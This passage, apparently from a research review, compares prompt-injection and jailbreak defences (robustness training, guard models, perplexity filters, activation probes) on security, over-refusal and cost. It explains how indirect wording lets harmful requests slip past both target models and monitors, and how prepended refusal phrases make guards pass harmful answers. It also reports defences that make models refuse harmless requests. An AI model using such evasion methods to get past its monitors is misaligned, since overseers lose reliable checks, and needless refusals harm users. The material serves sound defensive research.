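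These results favour training over two guards that classify text by whether it looks like an injection. They are weaker evidence about guards that check what the agent is about to do. RETA trains the target model to check, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's task. Google's user-instruction classifier makes much the same check from outside the model, and it was the best external defence in the Gemini study. Together, the two studies suggest that what a defence checks may matter more than whether the check is in the target model or in a guard.

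Robustness also depends on the attacks used in training. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B only on fixed attacks, the most effective adaptive attack succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 57.5% on the undefended model. Training on varied attacks from a model trained to write them lowered this to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning step and a reward for finishing the user's task lowered it to 7.5%.

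Neither He and colleagues nor Luo and Han (2026) put a guard in front of a model trained for robustness. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han tested combinations drawn from 15 defences against 19 jailbreak attacks. They list training as one stage at which a developer can defend a model, but all the defences they tested were external.

### What holds up and what depends on the test

The best-established difference in these experiments is between fixed and adaptive attacks, and it appears with both kinds of defence. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 22% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 42% of the time. Guards and training showed no such consistent difference, since a guard did best on Gemini 2.0 and training did best on Qwen3 4B.

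How many attempts the attacker gets can greatly affect the attack success rate. Meta-SecAlign's rate is 12.5% in the table but 78.8% in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker made up to 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task and needed only one to succeed. Under the same attack, the rate was 8.8% for the paper's own model, which was based on Qwen3.6 27B and trained on much stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts.

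They also changed what the model learns from. Meta-SecAlign's training keeps the model close to its undefended version, even on text with an injection, where the undefended version is unsafe. SecPO instead aims for the answer that the undefended model would have given without the injection:

*π*\*(*y* | *x*′) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*)

Here *x*′ is the input with the injection, *x* is the same input without it, *π*₀ is the undefended model and *π*\* is the ideal one. The developer can calculate the right-hand side because they inserted the injections in the training data.

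Chen and colleagues report that their model is as secure as GPT-5.5, which is far larger and also has external defences. This suggests that good training can make some of those defences unnecessary. But the comparison can't show how much training and the external defences each contribute, because the two systems use different target models.

A guard's effectiveness can depend more on the type of attack than on the attacker's search budget. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a guard model lowered one jailbreak attack's success rate on Vicuna 7B from 74% to 3%. Another attack got past the same guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

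Results also vary between target models. When Shi and colleagues tested fixed email attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting let through at most 3% of them, but it let through 75% of attacks in the calendar test on Gemini 2.0. Giving the model examples of prompt injections lowered the Actor-Critic attack's success rate from 98% to 89% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but from 98% to 15% on the more capable Pro version.

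A weak target model can make a defence look perfect. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in a test of Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B. None succeeded on the undefended model either, because it could rarely produce a valid tool call and completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. In a different set-up, He et al. found that the same undefended model completed 48.5% of harmless tasks.

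The task can also favour one kind of defence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that kept adapting to them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. However, the models had to protect fixed secrets, which a program can easily search for in an answer. Dangerous advice or an unwanted payment is harder for a program to detect.

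The protection from training may also depend on whether the surrounding system labels outside text. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 20.4% of the time when the system labelled the hostile text as outside data, and 32.0% when it presented everything as the user's words. To apply the label, an operator only has to know which text came from outside, which is usually clear for a web page or an email that an agent has just fetched. The paper objects that an operator can't know in advance which text is hostile, but labelling doesn't require this.

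## What guards cost in refusals, accuracy and computing

A guard can refuse harmless requests, spoil good answers, and add delay and expense, but most papers that introduce a guard measure only some of these effects. Wang, Ji and colleagues argue for judging guards by security, usefulness and efficiency together. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates eleven inference-time defences on all three, using six small open-weight models.

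### Eleven defences compared

The unsafe prompts came from XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built from 250 safe prompts that sound harmful and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One safe prompt is the question of why black beans should never be president. When a defence added a sample refusal to the prompt, a model declined to answer because it treated the question as racial discrimination. Zhang and colleagues also used ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the replies.

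The accuracy tests were school maths problems (GSM8K), instructions that a program can check (IFEval), and exam questions in health, law and maths (MMLU-Pro). Among the defences, intention analysis has the model work out what the user wants before it answers, goal prioritisation tells it to put safety above helpfulness, and self-reminder adds an instruction to respond safely. These are the results for Qwen2 7B.

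| Defence | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Ordinary requests refused | Maths problems solved | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 80% | 8.0 |
| SelfDefend | 0.5% | 52.4% | 36.6% | 50% | 8.1 |
| Intention analysis | 9.0% | 14.0% | 9.8% | 30% | 7.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 11.0% | 14.9% | 3.5% | 72% | 46.7 |
| Llama Guard | 14.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 80% | 8.2 |
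| LLM Self Defense | 14.0% | 21.6% | 3.2% | 80% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 14.0% | 18.4% | 43.3% | 80% | 8.9 |
| ICD (sample refusal) | 15.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 78% | 7.5 |
| Splitting words into smaller tokens | 18.5% | 16.1% | 13.0% | 68% | 7.8 |
| Self-reminder | 18.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 75% | 8.6 |
| Goal prioritisation | 18.6% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 2% | 7.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 19.1% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 65% | 9.4 |

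The table counts only full refusals. The paper also gives rates for partial refusals, but in some rows the two rates add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap.

### Why SelfDefend refused so much

SelfDefend hardly affected harmless requests in the original experiments, but in this retest it refused many of them, and the size of the effect varied greatly between target models. Each cell below gives the rate without SelfDefend, then the rate with it. The accuracy tests covered only three of the six models.

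| Target model | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Ordinary requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 8.5% | 6.8% → 21.6% | 1.6% → 29.9% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% → 0% | 6.4% → 53.2% | 2.8% → 14.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% | 1.6% → 4.4% | 81% → 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% → 1.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% | 2.0% → 67.7% | 55% → 1% |
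| Phi 3.5 Mini | 31.5% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 2.8% → 6.7% | – |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% | 1.6% → 36.6% | 80% → 50% |

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a defence can work. It can make the model refuse more of everything, or it can help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. SelfDefend mostly made models refuse more of everything. On every model tested, the refusal rate for safe XSTest prompts rose by more percentage points than the acceptance rate for unsafe ones fell.

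Harder test prompts explain part of the gap between the two studies. Wang, Wu and colleagues used AlpacaEval's everyday questions, whereas XSTest's safe prompts sound harmful. SelfDefend's many false alarms on OR-Bench also support this explanation. But harder prompts can't explain the whole gap, because SelfDefend also refused up to 68% of ordinary requests in the retest.

The choice of guard probably matters more. The original SelfDefend study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and specially trained versions of Llama 2 as guards. Zhang and colleagues don't name their guard, but their figures suggest that each target model guarded itself. A single guard would flag much the same requests whichever model it protected, as the perplexity filter did when it refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests on all six targets. SelfDefend's refusal rate ranged from 4% to 68%. The original study also tested a slightly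 older version of Mistral 7B, which answered at most about three percentage points fewer harmless requests when it had a trained guard.

The retest also seems to have used the direct prompt, the weaker of SelfDefend's two detection prompts. Zhang and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' early proposal, which had only that prompt. SelfDefend added 96 to 147 input tokens per request, which is about right for the direct prompt and a second copy of the question but too few for the longer intent prompt. The direct prompt had already done badly with GPT-3.5. It requires a bare "No" for harmless text, and a small model may add remarks that the system treats as a warning. Wu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes added extra sentences to its verdicts when they used it through ChatGPT.

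Differences in scoring explain little of the gap between the two results. The original study searched replies for refusal phrases and the retest used a model as judge, but SelfDefend's stock refusal is easy to recognise by either method. The retest is therefore good evidence against asking a 7B model with no training as a guard to guard itself with this prompt, but it shows little about SelfDefend with a more capable or specially trained guard.

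### Lost accuracy that is really refusal

SelfDefend, as originally designed, either releases the target model's answer unchanged or blocks it. It therefore can't lower accuracy by interfering with the model's normal abilities, as Zhang and colleagues suggest close self-scrutiny does. If the retest followed the original design, Mistral's fall from 55% to 1% on school maths means that the guard blocked nearly every problem Mistral would have solved. The guard's errors had little to do with how dangerous the questions were, since Mistral's accuracy on law questions fell by only half a percentage point.

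Llama Guard had a different weakness. With Llama 3.1 as the target, it cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 53% to 15% for health questions and from 31% to 9% for law, but accuracy on maths stayed at 48%. The questions have up to ten options, so 9% is no better than guessing. Llama Guard hardly increased refusals of safe XSTest prompts on Mistral or Qwen2, so an operator who tested it only on XSTest would not discover that it might be useless for a medical or legal service.

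Defences that change the prompt can make the answer worse. Paraphrasing lowered Llama's score on IFEval from 75% to 18%, probably because the rewrite dropped details such as a required format or length. A defence that rewrites prompts can therefore reduce accuracy without refusing anything, whereas a guard that only blocks reduces it mainly by refusing harmless prompts.

### The perplexity filter and other recommendations

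Zhang and colleagues recommend a perplexity filter as often the safest default for a general-purpose assistant, because it left accuracy on maths and exam questions unchanged. The filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. But an assistant with this filter refuses more than 40% of ordinary requests, which few users would accept, and the paper describes this kind of filter as the most prone to over-refusal. The filter also reduced acceptance of unsafe prompts only slightly, by 3.5 percentage points on Phi and by one point or less on the other five models.

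The threshold probably caused the refusals. Wang, Wu and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity among a benchmark's plain harmful requests, and their filter passed 99.4% of AlpacaEval prompts. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may have high perplexity without being attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the filter may mostly have blocked short questions, which give a language model little context for predicting the next word. A filter adds nothing to the prompt, yet the average prompt in the computing figures is 9 to 12 tokens longer with the filter than without it. This could be because the average left out blocked requests and most of those were short.

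A lenient threshold on a perplexity filter avoids false alarms but doesn't make the filter useful against fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks.

All the unsafe prompts in the study are plain requests, so the results don't measure how well any of the eleven defences stops a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues also recommend SmoothLLM for adversarial settings because it disrupts attacks that depend on particular tokens, but they tested no such attacks. They suggest Llama Guard as a balanced choice for consumer products, but it lowered acceptance of unsafe prompts by at most four percentage points, and on DeepSeek and Gemma acceptance rose by two. A guard that only blocks answers can't make a model accept more requests, so differences of this size are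 probably noise.

Plain requests are also the hardest test for defences that work by breaking up a trick, since these requests don't contain one. Paraphrasing increased acceptance of unsafe prompts on five of the six models, including a rise from 7.5% to 31.5% on Llama. Zhang and colleagues explain that a paraphrase often preserves the harmful intent, which would account for paraphrasing not helping, but not for the rise in acceptance. A paraphrase may also soften the wording that would have triggered a refusal. Splitting words into smaller tokens increased acceptance on four models, which fits Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that it weakened Vicuna's refusals.

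### Delay, computing and money

A defence can use many more tokens without taking much more time or energy. With Llama 3.1 as the target, Llama Guard increased input tokens per request from 67 to 789, but the time stayed at about 12.4 seconds and energy use hardly changed. SmoothLLM increased the output from 504 tokens to 3,016, and the time rose to 75 seconds. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but generates its answer one token at a time, so extra output causes much more delay than extra input. Zhang and colleagues group Llama Guard with SmoothLLM as the most expensive defences. That may be right for an operator who pays per token, but their measurements of time and energy don't support it.

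SelfDefend added 0.8 seconds on Mistral and 2.3 seconds on Phi, about as long as those models needed to write the extra tokens. The retest therefore seems to have run the check and the answer one after the other, or to have added their times. Either way, the figures don't reflect the time saved by running them in parallel.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 28 guard systems and measured delay and price separately. The table shows some results from a test on 1,300 texts.

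| Guard | Type | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Seconds per check | Cost per pass, one text at a time | Cost per pass, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised, run locally | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.12 | $0.015 |
| PolyGuard Qwen | Specialised, run locally | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.34 | $0.004 |
| Ministral 3B | General, through a provider | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.02 | – |
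| Mistral Large 3 | General, through a provider | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.85 | $1.90 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | General, through a provider | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $1.33 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General, through a provider | 93.1% | 0.0% | 2.13 | $1.13 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the slowest of these guards but cheaper than Mistral Large 3 or GPT-5.2. Ministral 3B was the cheapest when guards handled one text at a time, but it flagged 7% of harmless texts. Processing texts in batches cut Qwen3Guard's cost by a factor of eight and PolyGuard's by a factor of more than ninety. A live service can't always use batches, because a request may have to wait for others to arrive. The guards with no false alarms in *BELLS-O* could have a true false alarm rate as high as 1.3%, given the margin of error. On a service where harmful requests are rare, a rate that high could make most flags wrong.

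Across the benchmark, the best specialised guards detected harmful content about as well as large general models, and they were 5 to 10 times faster and about 10 times cheaper. The general models caught more jailbreak attempts with fewer false alarms, but they cost 10 to 50 times as much and took 5 to 10 times as long.

### One-off training and recurring checks

A guard's total cost grows with traffic, whereas a developer pays for most robustness training once. The size of that payment depends mainly on how the training finds its attacks. R2D2, which searches for attack strings, is expensive. By the count in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), the number of times the model must process an example in one training step, leaving aside the backward passes that compute corrections, is

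*u* + 2*a* + *a* · *s* · (*B* + 1)

where *u* is the number of ordinary examples, *a* the number of harmful ones, *s* the number of search steps and *B* the number of candidate strings per search step. R2D2 used 224 ordinary and 32 harmful examples. With five search steps and an invented 500 candidates, the training itself needs 288 passes and the search needs 80,160.

For continuous adversarial training (CAT), which changes embeddings instead of searching for text, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates the cost at about

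(4*k* + 8) · *N* · *T*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the target model, *T* the number of training tokens and *k* the number of steps used to find each change. With ten steps, this comes to 48*NT*, about eight times the usual estimate for ordinary training. The formula also implies that cost grows in proportion to the size of the model, and *MixAT* (2025) reports roughly that pattern in measured training costs for a method that combines both kinds of attack.

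A guard model with *G* parameters needs roughly 2*G* operations for each token it reads. If it reads *t* tokens per request, its total computing overtakes the cost of the training after

(4*k* + 8) · *N* · *T* / (2 · *G* · *t*)

requests. Take a target model with 27 billion parameters, ten steps and an invented 10 million training tokens. A guard with 8 billion parameters that reads 1,000 tokens per request would overtake the training after about 810,000 requests, which a popular service could receive in a day. An activation probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe for Gemma 3 27B would take about 34 billion requests. Training can therefore save a lot of computing compared with a separate guard model, but hardly any compared with a probe. Anthropic's cost estimates for its classifiers with and without a probe show a similar difference.

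The calculation assumes that the guard and the training protect equally well, which the experiments don't show. It also leaves out the computing needed for testing, which *MixAT* says was high enough to limit how many samples it could evaluate. A developer must repeat the training for each new target model but may be able to reuse a separate guard.

Training can also make a model handle harmless material worse, which affects every later request. If a user asks for a translation of an email that contains an instruction, the model should translate the instruction, not obey it or leave it out. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* examines 574 cases in which Llama 3.1 8B, without a defence, obeyed text that it should have processed as data. After training with SecAlign, which teaches a model to ignore injected instructions, the model handled the text correctly in 54% of these cases and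 suppressed it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, which adds optimised tokens to the input without changing the model's weights, it handled 27% correctly and suppressed 60%. Both defences scored about 99% on security. A user is less likely to notice a missing sentence in a translation than a refusal.

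## Whether guards catch the requests the target model would answer

A guard model can prevent harm only when it catches a harmful request that the target model would answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Sripad Karne, September 2026) measured how often guards catch such requests.

### Two kinds of recall

Ordinary recall counts all harmful requests alike. Karne splits them by what the target model does with them when it has no guard. Recall on answered requests, *A*, is the share that the guard flags among those the target answers. Recall on refused requests, *R*, is the share it flags among those the target refuses. If the target refuses a share *q* of the harmful requests, ordinary recall is

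*qR* + (1 − *q*)*A*

A good target model refuses most of the harmful requests in a benchmark, so the guard's recall on the few that the target would answer hardly affects its overall recall. In a hypothetical example, the target refuses 95% of the requests, and the guard catches 98% of those but only 10% of the rest. The guard's overall recall is about 94%, although it misses 90% of the harmful requests that the target would answer.

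Attack success rates can also give a guard too much credit. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted which part of a guarded system produced each refusal. When a guard read encoded harmful requests as the attacker had sent them, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals and the target model produced the rest. When the researchers showed the guard the unencoded requests, which no guard in real use would see, its share rose to 99%. Even the lower share may overstate the guard's contribution, because the guard acts first and is credited with refusing requests that the target would have refused anyway.

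### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared each in three wordings. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening. One version of each request was the original, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two.

Two language models checked that the request stayed the same and that each version was clearly more explicit than the last. Two people also checked 100 of the sets and found the request unchanged in 97% and 100% of them. They usually identified the indirect version as the least explicit, but they put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets, so the contrast between direct and blunt wording is less reliable.

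The target model was Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B. It replied to each version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording (53%), 71 in direct wording (11%) and 12 in blunt wording (2%). For 344 requests, it refused the blunt wording every time but answered a softer one.

Karne had the answers graded against the original request, to check whether the indirect requests were just milder ones that the model was right to answer. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer. Human annotators read a sample of 200 answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

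### What seven monitors caught

Four of the monitors were text guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard, a large model from OpenAI that reasons about a written policy. The other three, two probes and Latent Guard, read Gemma's activations. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations.

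| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests: recall on refused | Indirect requests: recall on answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
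| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Gemma refused 307 of the indirectly worded requests and answered 340. Llama Guard 3 caught about 80 of the refused requests (26%) and about 14 of the answered ones (4%), so Gemma had answered only about 14 of the roughly 94 requests the guard caught. An operator who tested the guard on blunt requests would see a recall of 94%, but Gemma refused 98% of those requests without the guard.

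The newest and largest guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, had the smallest gap between refused and answered requests when the wording was indirect. When the wording was direct, it caught 78% of refused requests but only 39% of answered ones. Its verdicts also changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, because its scores are so close together near the maximum that tiny numerical differences determine some verdicts. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

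Severity could explain part of the gap if Gemma answers the milder requests and the guards flag the worse ones. Karne split the results into eight categories of harm, and in every category the four text guards together caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. Differences between categories therefore can't explain the whole gap, but differences in severity within each category still might.

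Raising the false alarm limit to 10% reduced the number of requests WildGuard missed from 177 to 39 of the 344, but few services could accept a guard that flags one harmless request in ten. The pattern also held with Qwen3-32B as the target. Qwen3-32B answered 482 requests in indirect wording, including 470 that it answered only in that wording, and the best guard missed 195 of those 470.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) found a similar gap with 15 target models and different rewordings. Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the harmful requests that the models answered, about a quarter of its rate on those they refused. However, the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a listed stock phrase. When 135 of the replies counted as answers were audited, only 13 gave real harmful help. Most of the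 others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unlisted words. Karne's figures are more reliable here because a language model judged each whole reply, and most of its mistakes were of the opposite kind, with harmful answers labelled as evasions.

The problem is simpler with robots, because the models that drive them output only actions and can't refuse. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached harmful reasons to five ordinary kitchen tasks in a simulator. One robot model completed the task at least 95% of the time, however openly the instruction stated the harm. Three text guards flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt instructions but at most 6% of those that only implied the harm. People recognised the harmful purpose in 82% of the implied cases, so most of these instructions were clear enough to judge. The guards were built for chat, but setting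 new thresholds based on harmless robot instructions did not solve the problem. At false-alarm rates of 1% to 3%, 50% to 90% of the implied-harm runs still ended with the task done and no flag.

### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Karne's explanation is that the target model and its monitors both treat blunt wording as evidence of harm. Softer wording then makes the target more likely to answer harmful requests and the monitors less likely to flag them, so the target and monitors tend to fail on the same requests.

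Gemma's activations fit this explanation. Karne measured them along a harm direction (the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts), using the standard deviation among ordinary harmless prompts as the unit. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 in indirect wording and 4.9 in blunt wording, while those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 at every level of bluntness. Latent Guard flags prompts above about 2.1 on this scale, so it misses most of the requests that Gemma answers. The same kind of score, measured inside Qwen3Guard, also rose with blunter wording.

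These are correlations, so Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text alone. Half of the requests served to find the average direction *e* in which the activations moved from indirect to blunt wording, and the average length *s* of that move. For requests in the other half that Gemma had answered in indirect wording, the activations *h* became

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *s* · *e*

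where *α* is the size of the push. With no push, the guard flagged 26% of these requests.

| Direction of the push | Flagged at *α* = 0.5 | Flagged at *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt | 91% | 100% |
| The same, without its harm component | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, measured on harmless requests | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 28% | 26% |

The direction in the third row came from 450 harmless prompts in different wordings, so it reflects bluntness without any harmful content, yet it worked almost as well at full strength.

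The experiment tested one guard and pushed eight layers at once. Removing one harm direction may also leave other information about harm in place, and Karne describes the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it. The artificial push shows that bluntness can trigger a flag, but not how many of the guard's ordinary misses come from a lack of bluntness.

For some activation monitors, Mishra and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that the monitor reads the model's own decision to refuse. They tested 38 simple monitors that read either the end of the user's request or the last position before the reply. To detect this copying, they took pairs of models and looked only at requests that one refused and the other answered. Let *P*₁ be the chance that the first model's monitor scores a request which that model refused above one it answered, and let *P*₂ be the same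 for the second model. The test is

Π = *P*₁ + *P*₂ − 1

If a monitor gives each request the same score on both models, every success on one model is a failure on the other, so Π is zero. Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

The later position was also the better detector. There Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals, at the same false alarm rate, caught 32%. In the terms used above, a monitor's gain over the refusals is its recall minus *q*, or

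(1 − *q*)*A* − *q*(1 − *R*)

With the median values *q* = 0.32, *A* = 0.18 and *R* = 0.94, this is about 0.12 − 0.02, a gain of 10 percentage points. The median gain was 7 points, since medians across models don't combine exactly. All of the gain comes from requests labelled as answered, and the audit suggests that many of those replies were near-refusals. Every monitor that clearly beat the refusals on the full test set followed the model's own decision, so none was an independent check on it. Mishra and colleagues tested readers simpler than the production probes, which combine scores from many tokens.

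### Running several monitors together

If monitors missed different requests, an operator could run two and block whatever either flags. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. With each monitor at its usual threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, and the best single monitor missed 153. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116 at that rate.

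When Karne limited each pair of monitors to 1% false alarms in total, blocking every request that either monitor flagged never beat the best single monitor. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 163 requests. Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better and reduced this pair's misses to 133, making it the only pair to beat the best single monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184.

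Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than chance would predict. But the false alarm limit seems to have mattered at least as much. To keep a pair's combined false alarm rate within 1%, each monitor needs a stricter threshold and so misses more requests by itself. Even if the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been unrelated, the pair would have missed about 149 of the 344 requests, barely fewer than 153. The seven monitors are all generally weak on softly worded requests, but they don't miss exactly the same ones.

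### Retraining a guard on every wording

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each training run, Karne reset the guard's threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts. The table includes two harder tests of false alarms, one using harmless prompts rewritten in indirect wording and the other using XSTest's safe but harmful-sounding prompts.

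| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | Recall on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 1% | 0% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0% | 14% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16% | 11% | 64% |
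| Harmful and harmless requests, both in all three wordings | 89% | 1% | 9% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2% | 8% | 44% |
| The same without hard negatives, plus harmless requests with harmful-sounding words and a penalty | 88% | 1% | 5% | 52% |

Training the guard on harmful requests in all three wordings almost closed the gap, but the guard also began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, because only the harmful examples had used it. When harmless examples also came in all three wordings, false alarms on indirect prompts fell from 16% to 1%, while recall on answered requests stayed at 89%, compared with 24% before training.

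The remaining false alarms came mostly from harmful-sounding words in safe prompts. The retrained guard flagged 9% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the original guard had flagged 0.4%. Training on the original wording alone raised the figure to 14%, so the rewritten versions did not cause the increase. In both sets of training data, harmful-sounding words appeared almost entirely in harmful examples.

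The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, but they barely reduced the false alarms on XSTest. Recall stayed high on the held-out requests but fell back to the original guard's 44% on the other benchmarks. On requests framed with persuasive arguments, recall fell from 36% to 4%, below the original guard's 8%. OR-Bench's prompts approach sensitive subjects indirectly, much as persuasive attacks do, and all of them are labeled "safe", so the guard learned to treat that style as a sign of safety. When Karne added the same hard negatives to training on the original wording, with no rewritten versions to counteract them, recall on requests the target model answered fell to 4%.

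A better remedy was to add harmless requests that contain harmful-sounding words, again in all three wordings, along with a penalty for changing the guard's verdicts on harmless text. For a harmless example *x* with the correct label *y*, the loss was

−log *p*(*y* | *x*) + Σ *s*ₖ (log *s*ₖ − log *t*ₖ)

where *s*ₖ is the probability that the guard in training gives to verdict *k*, and *t*ₖ is the original guard's probability for it. The second term grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. This halved the false alarms on XSTest to 5%, but recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%.

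The same training also raised Llama Guard 3's recall on answered requests from 5% to 91%. False alarms were a bigger problem with this guard, reaching 30% on XSTest, or 13% with the final remedy. All the requests in these experiments were single messages in English, and Karne did not test the retrained guards against an adaptive attacker.

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report a similar failure in a guard that checks answers. They relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, because the guard began to treat the whole subject as safe.

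Another approach trains a guard to give the same verdict to every paraphrase of a text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, generated paraphrases of answers and calculated the guard's safety score *p*ᵢ for each. They then trained the guard to reduce

(1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

where *p̂* is a common target for all *n* paraphrases. The method needs no new human labels, and it reduced how often a paraphrase reversed the verdict in all six guards they tested. But a guard can be consistently wrong. When Pinneri and Louizos used the plain average of the scores as the target, guards drifted towards calling everything safe and became less accurate. They had to choose a more cautious target to avoid this.

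### Refusal phrases that make an answer look safe

A guard that reads the target model's answer depends less on the user's wording, but it can learn a shortcut of its own. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that some guards treat a refusal phrase as a sign that the whole answer is safe, even if harmful content follows. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether apologies mislead language models used as safety judges.

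The training data encourages this shortcut. Developers often get safe answers from models that refuse and harmful answers from models without safety training. WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". In the training data for another guard, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

Feng and colleagues added short refusal phrases to otherwise unchanged harmful answers. The table shows how often at least one of three phrases, placed at the start of an answer, changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. The control column gives the same rate for three sentences that don't refuse anything.

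| Guard | Refusal phrase | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |

These are shares of all the harmful answers, including those a guard missed even without the phrases. WildGuard had caught 67% of them without the phrases, so the phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The phrases hardly affected Nemotron Safety Guard. The developers of its training dataset had added 5,200 safe answers with more varied ways of declining, such as explaining the danger or offering other help. The researchers inserted the phrases, so the rates don't show how often a target model would produce such an answer.

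To reduce the effect without retraining, Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of each guard that produce it. They kept the weights fixed and learned a switch for every attention head and neuron. The parts left on, *M*, had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, and the parts switched off, 1 − *M*, had to reproduce its mistaken ones. The loss was

10 *L*꜀ₒᵣᵣₑ꜀ₜ(*M*) + *L*ₘᵢₛₜₐₖₑₙ(1 − *M*) + 10 *L*ₛᵢzₑ

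where the last term keeps the number of switched-off parts small. The researchers then disabled those parts permanently, which adds no delay.

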